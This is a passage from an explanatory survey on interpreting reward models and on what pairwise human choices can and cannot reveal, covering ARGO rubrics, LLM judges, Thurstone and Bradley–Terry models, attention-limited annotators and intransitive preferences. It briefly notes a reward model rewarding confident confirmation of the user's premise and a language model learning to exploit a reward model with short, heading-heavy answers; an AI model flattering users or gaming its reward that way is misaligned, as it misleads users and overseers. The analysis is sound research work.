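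Calderon and colleagues accept that their method isn't causal, and added a test that goes beyond prediction. They asked two language models to write responses with a judge's four top attributes in mind, then compared these with the same models' ordinary responses. The judge Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the guided responses 86% of the time for one writing model and 63% for the other, against 65% and 44% when the four attributes were random. The reward model QRM preferred them 55% and 50% of the time, against 44% and 36% with random attributes. So the rule for QRM picked out better attributes than chance would, but QRM preferred the responses guided by it hardly more often than the ordinary ones.

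### Rules drawn from preference datasets

Movva and colleagues began without the annotators' choices. They turned each response into an embedding, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for a given pair. GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs. The researchers kept a description only if another language model, applying it to new pairs, gave answers that correlated with the feature's activity. They then regressed the annotators' choices on each feature, controlling for the difference in length.

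The prediction score is the chance that a pair won by the first response gets a higher predicted value than a pair won by the second. Guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices, so a few readable features achieve about two thirds of that model's improvement over guessing.

The method explains data, and a reader could easily mistake some of its findings for people's values. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that stressed sustainability won 34% less often. But three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The rule is accurate for these pairs, but a reward model might also apply it to questions about sustainability.

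For one feature, Movva and colleagues also checked that the preference data affect a reward model trained on them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of unsafe content. When the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of those votes before training, the model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%). Its performance elsewhere stayed about the same.

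Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, dispense with coefficients altogether. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges responses by it. Findeis and colleagues start from the choices and look for the constitution $c$, of at most $n$ principles, that best reproduces them:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |c|\le n,$$

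where $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for those of a language model $M$ that follows $c$. A language model proposes principles for each pair, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to the dataset, and the principles with the most correct choices, minus the incorrect ones, form the constitution. Findeis and colleagues describe the result as a lossy and non-unique compression of the data.

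*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has the most exact rules. Each is an expression that a computer evaluates as true or false, so no judge has to interpret it. The paper keeps a pattern if its association with winning holds in two separate parts of the data. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, the odds of being the preferred response were 161 times as high with apologetic refusal wording as without it. In the Focus part, longer and heavily formatted responses tended to lose.

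Ravuru and Srivastava describe these findings as known reward-model biases, but they ran this analysis without a reward model, so it explains only the data. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena's votes could easily have the opposite preference about refusals.

### ARGO

OpenAI's method, ARGO, aims at the reward model itself. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, look for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, that makes a pairwise judge imitate the reward model. They compare probabilities and not just winners. If $p$ is the reward model's probability that the first response wins and $q$ is the judge's, the aim is

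$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\Big],$$

which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. In the running example $p$ is 77%. A judge that also gives 77% incurs no cost, one that gives 50% costs 0.15, and one that gives 95% costs 0.19. Picking the right winner with far too much confidence is worse, by this measure, than having no opinion.

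The search is a reinforcement-learning loop. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics. A judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the rubric is scored by how well the judge's verdicts agree with the reward model's. An update then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring rubrics, and a summary of what worked goes into the prompt for the next round.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A) and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies (Population B). The rubric for A puts relevance and concrete deliverables first, with deliverables "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also rewards accepting the user's premise as valid and confirming it in a confident tone. The rubric for B rewards exact answers with few extras and refusals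 of under 60 words, and penalises invented details and menus of options. A developer could act on this contrast. But Sodhi and colleagues point out that the two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast isn't purely one of taste.

On new pairs for Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% agreement, and rubrics trained on the users' raw choices reached about 64%. The first set of rubrics explains the reward model, while the second explains the data. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out the noise in people's choices, which makes it easier to imitate. If so, the extra 12 points are weak evidence that the rubric captures the users better. The reward model may have smoothed away some real disagreement between users along with the noise.

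ARGO also produced a rubric for a reward model that compares web pages, which gave the most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to whether the page works. In one example, the reward model preferred an attractive page with broken buttons. Human raters had supplied the training data by comparing how pages looked, so the problem may be what they were asked to judge. The broken buttons may still have lowered the page's score. Fixing them and scoring the page again would show whether they did.

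### How much an agreement figure is worth

Guessing picks the right winner half the time. Agreement of 76% is therefore about half of the way from guessing to perfection, and 64% is a little over a quarter. Even 50% is too low a baseline if one option wins more often than the other. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority vote of three language-model judges matched the experts' majority on 69.2% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

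$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each side kept its habits but chose independently. Here it was only 0.30, which implies that chance would have produced about 56%.

The highest accuracy a rule can reach also depends on whether it predicts the choices of people or of a reward model. People disagree with one another, so no rule can predict all their choices, and the strongest judge that Calderon and colleagues tried on human choices did no better than their regression. A scalar reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, so annotator noise can't explain a rule's errors in predicting its verdicts. If a rule gets 30% of Skywork's verdicts wrong, it either lacks something that affects the score or combines its attributes in the wrong way.

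The most useful baseline is the same judge without the rule. On human choices from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, Findeis and colleagues found that a judge agreed with the labels about as often with their constitutions as without one. Excellent or empty principles could have produced that result, so the researchers reversed all the labels. The judge then agreed with 34% of the labels on its own and 61% with a constitution, which is much better evidence that the principles carry information about the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing when given constitutions that GPT-4o had written for reversed labels, so agreement depends on the judge as well as the rule.

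A rubric can make a judge less accurate. In one test in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a judge was right on 55.6% of pairs with no rubric, 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone, and 72.4% with the paper's refined rubrics. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how their judge does without a rubric. A capable judge and a reward model will agree on many pairs just because one response is better, so it is hard to tell how much of the 76% is due to ARGO's rubric.

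### When the judge fills in the rule

Suppose a rubric lists accuracy and friendliness, and response A is more accurate but B is friendlier. The rubric doesn't determine a winner unless it states how much friendliness makes up for an error. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate this with a question about how to get to campus. One answer names two options and mentions the cost, and the other briefly recommends one. Two sets of weights on four criteria are both consistent with the rubric, but the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with one set and loses by the same margin with the other.

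Judges tend to pick a winner even when their instructions don't support one. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact result on each of five criteria and told them to declare a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The models made no mistakes when this rule gave an answer. When the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases. They chose the same response in both presentation orders 577 times, and each time they chose the one that won on more criteria, although the instructions had banned deciding that way.

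Models with reasoning on almost never did this (2 violations in 9,720 judgements). But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. When GPT-6.1-sol was given actual responses with no trade-off specified, it did not state the premise behind its decision in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

ARGO's early rubrics for Population B had elaborate caps and overrides, and those from the middle of training gave explicit weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The last and most accurate ones dropped most of the weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. Agreement went up, but the rubrics no longer show how the judge decides between competing criteria. Developers most need to see those decisions, since two reward models could both value accuracy and friendliness and still disagree whenever those criteria conflict.

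A regression doesn't leave this gap, because its coefficients fix every trade-off. Its predictions still depend on who measures the attributes. Pan and colleagues took people's own ratings of responses on several criteria and predicted their overall choices with the strict rule above. The predictions were wrong in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, but in 28.8% when they replaced each person's ratings with the average of other people's. If a language model supplies the measurements, a failed prediction may mean only that the model and the annotator disagree about which response is clearer.

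### Different rules with the same verdicts

Even with exact measurements, a rule about length does not explain the verdicts if it predicts them only because long responses tend to have headings. If a reward model always prefers the response with more headings, and that response is also the longer one in 900 of 1,000 test pairs, the rule "the longer response wins" matches 90% of the verdicts. That is higher agreement than Calderon and colleagues reached for any reward model or judge.

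The rules that Calderon and colleagues fitted to real reward models have a milder form of this problem. Removing every domain-specific attribute and weight lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for both QRM and Skywork. The rules with and without these parts give rather different accounts of what the models reward in, say, legal advice, and accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one account over the other.

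Ravuru and Srivastava also studied classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative, and showed that a pattern can predict well without being a cause. Their search found word patterns that predicted the correct label well, with odds ratios averaging about 5. They then edited 13 of these patterns out of reviews while keeping the sentiment. None of the edits changed the output significantly, apparently because the classifier could rely on the rest of the review.

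In the headings example, the length rule fails on all 100 pairs in which the shorter response has more headings. Such pairs are rare in a random sample, so the rule's overall agreement with the reward model is still high. Training a language model against the reward model can make these pairs common, because the language model may learn to write short responses full of headings. A developer who relied on the length rule would be watching for long responses instead.

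## What pairwise choices can and cannot determine

In the headings example, the length rule and the headings rule pick the same winner in 900 of 1,000 pairs, so we can't tell from those 900 pairs which rule the reward model follows. People's choices can also fit more than one explanation, and sometimes no number of further choices would show which one is right. Anyone who wants to infer what people value from their choices therefore has to make assumptions. Psychologists and statisticians had worked out many of these assumptions decades before anyone trained a reward model.

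### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

People who compare the same two things repeatedly don't always pick the same one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the things are. He supposed that an item, such as a sample of handwriting, makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. Its impressions have an average, the scale value $S$, and a spread σ. On each occasion the judge picks whichever item makes the better impression. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

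$$S_1-S_2=x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the share of judgements that favour item 1, converted to a standard normal score (0 for 50%, 0.73 for 77%, 1.28 for 90%). The correlation $r$ describes how the impressions of the two items vary together. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both items, which makes $r$ positive. If a good impression of one item makes the other look worse, $r$ is negative.

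Thurstone pointed out that nobody can solve these equations if every pair has its own correlation, because each observed share then brings a new unknown with it. If all pairs have the same correlation, five items are enough, since they give ten observed shares for nine unknowns. In the simplest version, which he called Case V, the impressions are uncorrelated and all have the same spread. That spread becomes the unit of measurement, and the law shrinks to

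$$S_1-S_2=\sqrt2\,x_{12}.$$

In the running example, 77% of people choose A, so A lies 1.04 units above B.

The assumption of equal spreads affects the size of the gaps inferred from choices. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three specimens, each with a spread one and a half times that of the one before. The gap between the second and third is one and a half times the gap between the first and second, yet 71% of judgements favour the better specimen in each pair. Anyone who assumed equal spreads would conclude that the two gaps were the same size.

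Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct". He defined it as whatever spacing makes the impressions of each item normally distributed, though he believed experiments could show whether another distribution fitted better.

### Bradley, Terry and Luce

The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure as Case V, but with a logistic curve instead of a normal one. It has been reinvented often. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect about two dozen ways to derive it, beginning with Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s.

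One of these routes starts from a rule about odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, if the odds that A beats B are 3.3 to 1 and the odds that B beats C are also 3.3 to 1, then the odds that A beats C are the product, about 11 to 1. I. J. Good showed in 1955 that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the model. R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 by assuming that, in choices from sets of any size, the relative chances of two options don't depend on what else is available. Luce's theory gives each option a positive strength, which corresponds to $e^r$ for a response with score $r$. The choice probabilities determine these strengths except for a common multiplier, which adds the same constant to every score.

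The normal and logistic versions fit any single pair equally well, because either can match any percentage with a suitable gap. Their predictions differ slightly when gaps have to add up. If 77% of people prefer A to B and 77% prefer B to C, the logistic version predicts that 91.7% will prefer A to C, and the normal version predicts 92.9%. Telling the two apart would take about 2,000 judgements of A against C, even if we knew the other two percentages exactly. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results in practice.

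The normal curve would arise if a judge's impression were the sum of many small signals, and the logistic curve if it were the strongest of them. A preference dataset with one judgement per pair provides almost no evidence about which account is right.

### The unit of the scale and the links between items

Pairwise choices determine the size of a difference in value only relative to the noise in annotators' judgements. Suppose annotators cared as much about the difference between A and B as before, but their judgements became half as noisy. The log odds of choosing A would double from 1.2 to 2.4, and the share choosing A would rise from 77% to 92%. A reward model trained on the new choices would learn a gap twice as large. So if one group's reward model has a larger gap for politeness than another's, the first group may care more about politeness or may judge more consistently.

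A group can also be divided without the percentages showing it. Thurstone thought his law could safely be applied to a group unless it was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. A share of 77% could come from people who all lean mildly towards A, or from two equal groups of whom 97% and 57% choose A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, report that pairwise choices do not always determine such a mixture of groups. Two groups can be recovered in nearly all cases if the data include every pair among at least five items, but most preference datasets are far from meeting that condition.

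Scores are comparable only between responses linked by a chain of comparisons. If one set of responses is never compared with another, adding 5 to every score in the first set changes no prediction for the comparisons in the data. In 1957, Lester Ford proved that the best-fitting scores are finite exactly when a stricter condition holds: however we divide the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other. A dataset with an undefeated response doesn't meet this condition, and the fit keeps improving as that response's score rises.

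Preference data for reward models fail both conditions about as badly as possible. A dataset of 50,000 prompts, with two responses each and one choice per pair, consists of 50,000 unconnected pairs, each with an undefeated winner. Chatbot Arena data are very different when people use them to rank the chatbots themselves. Sun and colleagues count 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average.

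Reward models work anyway because the network applies what it learns about one response to others with similar internal representations. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data, such a network predicts the choice probabilities accurately if the true reward varies smoothly with the representation and training comes close enough to the best fit. This result depends heavily on the smoothness assumption, which lets a choice about one response influence the scores of thousands of others. The language model that supplies the representation determines which others are affected.

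### A zero point for every prompt

Similarity can connect responses to different prompts. But because a reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response, it can still add a different constant to its scores for each prompt without changing any prediction.

Even knowing exactly how a language model behaves before and after training would not reveal these constants. Christian and colleagues work backwards from two language models to the reward that would turn one into the other. The reward for a response depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give it, and on an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

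A trained network has a zero point for each prompt, left over from its starting weights and the course of training. Differences between these zero points can look like a preference. If a reward model gives answers to mathematics questions an average score of 3 and answers to medical questions an average of −1, the annotators' choices don't imply that the mathematics answers are better. Similarly, if responses with headings and responses without them answer different prompts, the difference in their average scores mixes the effect of headings with the difference in zero points. Reber and colleagues avoid this by comparing rewrites of the same response.

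### Attributes that rise together

Even within one prompt, choices may not determine how much each attribute matters. Suppose that in every pair the more detailed response is also the longer one, and that the two differences are always equal. As in the earlier example of length and formatting, the choices then determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 1.2, length might have a weight of 1.0 and detail 0.2. Length could even have a weight of 3.0 and detail −1.8, in which case people would dislike detail but still prefer the more detailed response because it is longer. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but it would not help separate the two weights.

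People's choices between two responses of equal length but different amounts of detail would distinguish the three sets of weights. If one response had one unit more detail, the three sets predict that 55%, 73% or 14% of people would choose it.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that choices provide direct information about the weights only along the directions covered by the attribute differences in the pairs. The number of comparisons alone therefore doesn't show how well we know the weights. In simulations, the paper's method produced 90% intervals that contained people's true weights about 89% of the time after only 10 comparisons. But one of the tasks has 29 weights, and 10 comparisons can cover at most 10 directions. Information about the others had to come from the starting assumptions, and the intervals did well partly because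 the simulated people were drawn from those same assumptions.

Attributes that nearly always rise together cause a milder version of the problem. If two differences have a correlation of 0.94, as ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores did, estimating each weight takes eight to nine times as many pairs as it would if they were uncorrelated. Estimating the weights also relies on an unstated assumption that only the listed attributes matter. Fang and colleagues explain that if each item may also have some merit of its own, the data can't separate that merit from attributes of the item that stay the same in every comparison. A response's length never changes, so a weight on length is meaningful only if we rule out or restrict such unlisted merit.

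### Value, attention and default tendencies

So far the annotators have at least noticed whatever they care about. In practice they have limited time, and a false claim takes longer to spot than a missing heading. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds this to the model of choice by writing the log odds of choosing A as

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta.$$

The value gap Δ is how much better A is than B by the intended standard, once the annotator has considered everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which can't be negative, scales the gap's effect on the choice. The default tendency η pushes the choice one way regardless of the value gap, for instance because A comes first or has a familiar format. The formula is based on an economic theory in which people gather information only while it seems worth the effort.

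Let β = 1 mean full attention. The log odds of 1.2 in the running example then have many possible explanations, including these four.

| Value gap Δ | Attention β | Default η | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0 | any | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −1.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

People may mildly prefer A, have an overwhelming reason to prefer it that they barely notice, or see no difference in value and choose it out of habit. In the last row, B is the better response, but the default tendency to choose A outweighs that advantage.

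Xing proves that the same ambiguity affects any set of comparisons. Whatever values and attention levels we assume, setting the default tendency for each pair to $\eta=\ell-\beta\Delta$ reproduces the observed choices exactly. If we rule out default tendencies, the choices show which response in each pair has the higher value, but not by how much, because a larger gap with less attention would produce the same choices.

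The ambiguity is most troubling when the votes split evenly. Two medical answers might get 50% each because they give the same advice in different words, or because one contains a dangerous dose that annotators overlook. Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A Bradley–Terry model learns a reward gap of zero in both cases. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in authoritative text, which suggests that hidden differences are common enough to worry about.

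Collecting more votes on the same pair doesn't help, and Xing uses Fisher information to show why. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as we vary an unknown. For the three unknowns η, Δ and β, one vote provides the information matrix

$$q(1-q)\,vv^{\top},\qquad v=(1,\ \beta,\ \Delta),$$

where $q$ is the probability of choosing A. The entries of $v$ are the rates at which the log odds change with η, Δ and β. A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that it contains information about a single combination of the three unknowns. At β = 1 and Δ = 1.2, for example, raising the value gap by 0.12 and lowering attention by 0.1 leaves the log odds almost unchanged. Further votes on the pair multiply the matrix without raising its rank, so they measure the 1.2 more precisely and nothing else.

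Low attention increases the number of votes needed, even if we know the attention level and there is no default tendency. Suppose the value gap is either +1 or −1, and we want to find out which with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's bound gives a minimum of 4 votes at full attention and 325 at one tenth of full attention.

One could object that the proof guarantees that choices cannot determine the values, because it gives every pair its own attention level and its own default. Thurstone's equations were insoluble for the same reason, and he solved them by assuming that the correlation was constant. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no default tendencies, the choices do determine the values, up to the usual constant and unit. The proof therefore shows that some such assumption is necessary, but not how far real annotators depart from it. Xing reanalyses an experiment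 in which 25 people compared the angles of tilted bars, and finds that the strength of the link between the true difference and the choice varied sixfold from person to person. That variation is large, but it is between people, and in a task about eyesight.

A good fit wouldn't justify the assumption either. If each response has its own default appeal $b$, perhaps from a familiar layout, and attention is constant, then scores of $\beta R+b$ fit the choices perfectly, where $R$ is the response's value. The fit wouldn't reveal that the reward model is rewarding the layout. Uneven attention can be detectable because it can produce circular preferences, but a consistent liking for a layout doesn't produce them.

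### Different reward models from the same choices

Reward models trained on the same pairwise choices can still disagree, which shows that the choices leave something important undetermined. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. One developer had trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". The choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how differently the ten models ranked the tokens.

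The ten models also differed in size and training, but the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models persisted when the same group later held everything except the base model fixed. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 choices, and even then a reward model based on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed clearly from both. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 choices. The method used to train those two is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, so it may also preserve its leanings.

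The researchers traced the difference to the base language models. Before any reward training, Llama gave relatively high probabilities to words such as "success", and Gemma to words such as "friends". This fits the role of similarity in reward models. Few annotators ever choose between an answer that praises love and one that praises freedom, so the reward model has to score such answers by their similarity to answers in other comparisons, and that similarity comes from the base model.

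The arbitrary zero points can't explain these results, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Incomplete training might explain part of them, since the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights and went through the data twice, so the networks may not have learned everything they could from the choices. The narrowing with more data also suggests that the Llama and Gemma models lacked relevant choices, which is a shortage of data rather than a limit on what pairwise choices can determine.

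### Questions that a reward model can settle and its training data cannot

The experiment on one-word answers also suggests a strong argument that a reward model's preferences can be explained. Annotators couldn't judge 256,000 answers to one question, but a trained reward model can score them all. Its scores aren't affected by fatigue or by overlooking the end of a response, and researchers can read them directly instead of inferring them from noisy choices. A researcher can test whether the model favours length or detail by writing responses of equal length with different amounts of detail and comparing their scores. The model's zero point for each prompt is just as easy to read.

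Most of the limits on what choices determine are therefore limits on claims about people. Suppose adding detail at a constant length raises a reward model's score by 1.0. This is a fact about the model even if detail and length always rose together in its training data. But in that case, no one could tell from the annotators' choices whether they cared about detail, and the 1.0 reflects how the network happened to divide the score between detail and length.

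A regression on a reward model's preferences over a fixed set of pairs has the same problem as a regression on human choices. If length and detail rise together in those pairs, their coefficients are arbitrary. Access to the reward model helps only if researchers use it to score a new pair in which the two don't rise together. When they can't get such a pair, they can still report only what every equivalent solution has in common. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) does this for a model with correlated performances. The data determine measures of how dissimilar two chatbots are, even though they can't determine the correlations uniquely.

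### What further data could add

The simplest way to separate attributes that rise together is to design better pairs. Comparing responses to different prompts could similarly link the prompts' zero points. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing only responses to the same prompt has no inherent advantage, and that mixing prompts can make training more effective. It is less clear what annotators would mean by preferring an answer about tax to a poem. They might judge how well each response answers its prompt, or how much they like the topic, and the zero points would depend on which they judged.

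Measuring how strongly someone prefers one response to another helps determine the size of the gap between the responses' rewards. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that if someone strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, we can infer that they prefer B to C without asking. Rating strength takes annotators extra effort, and people find it hard to rate their own certainty, so the method can use response times instead, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Some people read faster than others, so it compares times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one annotator. It then trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster choices.

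In principle, a complete ranking of preferences by strength determines the scores up to a constant and a unit, without any assumption about the shape of the noise. In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues used response times as a signal of preference strength and matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83% of the data. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times, which shows that it came from the timing. But in all the simulations, people tended to decide faster when the gap between scores was larger, and real annotators may do so less reliably.

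In the experiment with tilted bars, people's average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits). A single response time contained 0.035 bits, which is still very little but adds up over many trials.

Response times seem unlikely to help distinguish close pairs from pairs with hidden differences, although Xing suggests they could. An annotator who overlooks a dangerous dose sees two equally good answers, and may take just as long over them as over a real tie. Strength ratings have the same weakness, because nobody reports a strong preference based on an error they didn't notice. The bar comparisons did not test this, since all their differences were visible.

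Changing how much attention annotators pay looks more promising. Suppose that extra time or a fact-checking tool raised β by half and left the default tendency alone. If people value A more, the share choosing A would rise from 77% to 86%. If they value both equally, it would stay at 77%, and if they would value B more on reflection, as in the last row of the table, it would fall to 65%. The direction of the change therefore shows which response people value more, even if the size of the default tendency is unknown. But the change doesn't distinguish a gap of 1.2 at full attention from a gap of 12 at one tenth of full attention, because both would lead to 86%. To distinguish them, a researcher would need to find out how close the annotators were to full attention before the change, perhaps by comparing their choices with those of experts who had as much time as they wanted.

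## Whether preferences fit on a single scale

A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent intransitive preferences, which run in a circle. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To agree with all three preferences, the model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Different training data would not change this, nor would closer attention from the people choosing. Psychologists began looking for intransitive preferences in the 1950s and still disagree about whether anyone has found them.

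### Weak and strong transitivity

People sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair again, so a single circle of choices may be an accident. Researchers therefore define a preference by how often someone makes a choice. A person prefers A to B if the probability of choosing A, written $P(A,B)$, is above one half. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that

$$P(A,B)\ge\tfrac12\ \text{ and }\ P(B,C)\ge\tfrac12\ \text{ imply }\ P(A,C)\ge\tfrac12 .$$

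Strong stochastic transitivity starts from the same two premises but requires more of the third pair:

$$P(A,C)\ge\max\{P(A,B),\,P(B,C)\}.$$

If 77% choose A over B and 77% choose B over C, the weak condition requires that at least 50% choose A over C, and the strong condition requires at least 77%. The Bradley–Terry model requires about 92%. If 80% chose A over C, the preferences would contradict the Bradley–Terry model without being circular.

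### Tversky's experiments

The psychologist Amos Tversky suspected that earlier experiments had found no reliable circles because nobody had known which choices would produce them. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) started from a rule that people might plausibly follow. For example, an annotator might care most about accuracy but pick the clearer response when two responses differ by only one error. Response X has two errors and is the clearest, Y has one error and is less clear, and Z has no errors and is the least clear. The annotator picks X over Y and Y over Z for clarity, but Z over X for accuracy.

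Tversky designed five gambles to get people to use this rule. The prizes fell from \$5.00 to \$4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a slice of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, Tversky kept the eight whose choices showed signs of the expected pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember.

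When choosing between neighbouring gambles, one student chose the larger prize 75 to 85% of the time, but the same student chose the \$5.00 gamble over the \$4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and for five of them the violation was significant by Tversky's test.

In another experiment, 15 students, selected from a group of 36, chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. About 31% of the triples of applicants were circular, whereas transitive preferences with random variation would have produced 20%. None of the students had noticed the circular choices, and one who was shown the record said it must have been a mistake.

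Tversky selected the students using separate choices, so the selection doesn't undermine the finding about any one of them. But because they were selected, the experiments can't show how common circular preferences are.

### Changing preferences that are never circular

Iverson and Falmagne pointed out in 1985 that Tversky's test relied on a distribution that doesn't apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reports that only one of the violations remained significant with the correct distribution.

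Regenwetter and colleagues also object to the weak condition itself, with the example of a professor who always picks the nearer of two meeting places. She teaches in a different building each Monday, Wednesday and Friday. On Monday the order of the three possible places from nearest to farthest is A, B, C, on Wednesday it is B, C, A, and on Friday it is C, A, B. Over many weeks she picks A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity even though her preferences are transitive every day.

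There is a limit to how much changing preferences can explain. If she prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, she must hold both preferences at once at least 80% of the time, and whenever she does, she also prefers A to C. In general,

$$P(A,C)\ \ge\ P(A,B)+P(B,C)-1,$$

which is the same as saying that the three probabilities around a circle, $P(A,B)+P(B,C)+P(C,A)$, can't add up to more than 2. Circular majorities of two thirds each are just within the limit.

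Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded such a limit somewhere, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. The student described above chose the \$5.00 gamble over the \$4.25 gamble 45% of the time, the \$4.25 over the \$4.00 85% of the time, and the \$4.00 over the \$5.00 85% of the time. These proportions add up to 2.15, but with 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for this student's violations (p = 0.34).

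Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 sets of choices broke the limits significantly, fewer than expected by chance. Both came from the same person, who may be a real exception. *Risky decision making* (2016) notes that later experiments also failed to find the circles that several theories of choice predict. Circular preferences in individuals therefore seem to be rare, at least for gambles. Mild circles could still exist undetected, because transitive preferences that change could produce the same choices.

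### Comparing attribute by attribute

Tversky also worked out which ways of comparing options are compatible with a single scale. In the additive difference model, a person compares two options one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages and disadvantages. Writing $u_i$ for the value of attribute $i$, the person prefers A to B if

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(A)-u_i(B)\big)>0 .$$

Each function $\phi_i$ turns a difference in one attribute into an advantage. It increases with the difference, and reversing the difference reverses its sign.

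A scalar reward model with additive attributes is the case in which every $\phi_i$ is a straight line. If $\phi_i(\delta)=w_i\delta$, the sum becomes

$$\sum_i w_i u_i(A)-\sum_i w_i u_i(B)=r_A-r_B,$$

so comparing attribute by attribute gives the same answer as scoring each response separately and subtracting. (An undesirable attribute, such as unsupported claims, has to count negatively in $u_i$.)

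The two methods can disagree when the functions are curved. Suppose three responses have these values.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With equal weights, each response scores 6 and all three tie. Now suppose the person gives larger differences extra weight, so that a difference of 2 counts for 4 while a difference of 1 counts for 1. X is ahead of Y by 2 in accuracy and behind by 1 in both clarity and tone, so X wins by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. By the same arithmetic, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so the person's preferences are circular even though they used all the information about every response.

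Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the additive difference model is transitive for every possible set of options only if all the functions are straight lines. With two attributes, both functions can be curved, but one must be a horizontally stretched copy of the other. With one attribute, the preferences are always transitive.

The theorem restricts only how people compare values, so a tenth heading can still add less value than the first, as long as differences in value count in proportion to their size. A scalar reward model is also transitive when attributes interact, for instance when headings help most in long texts, though the additive difference model doesn't cover this case.

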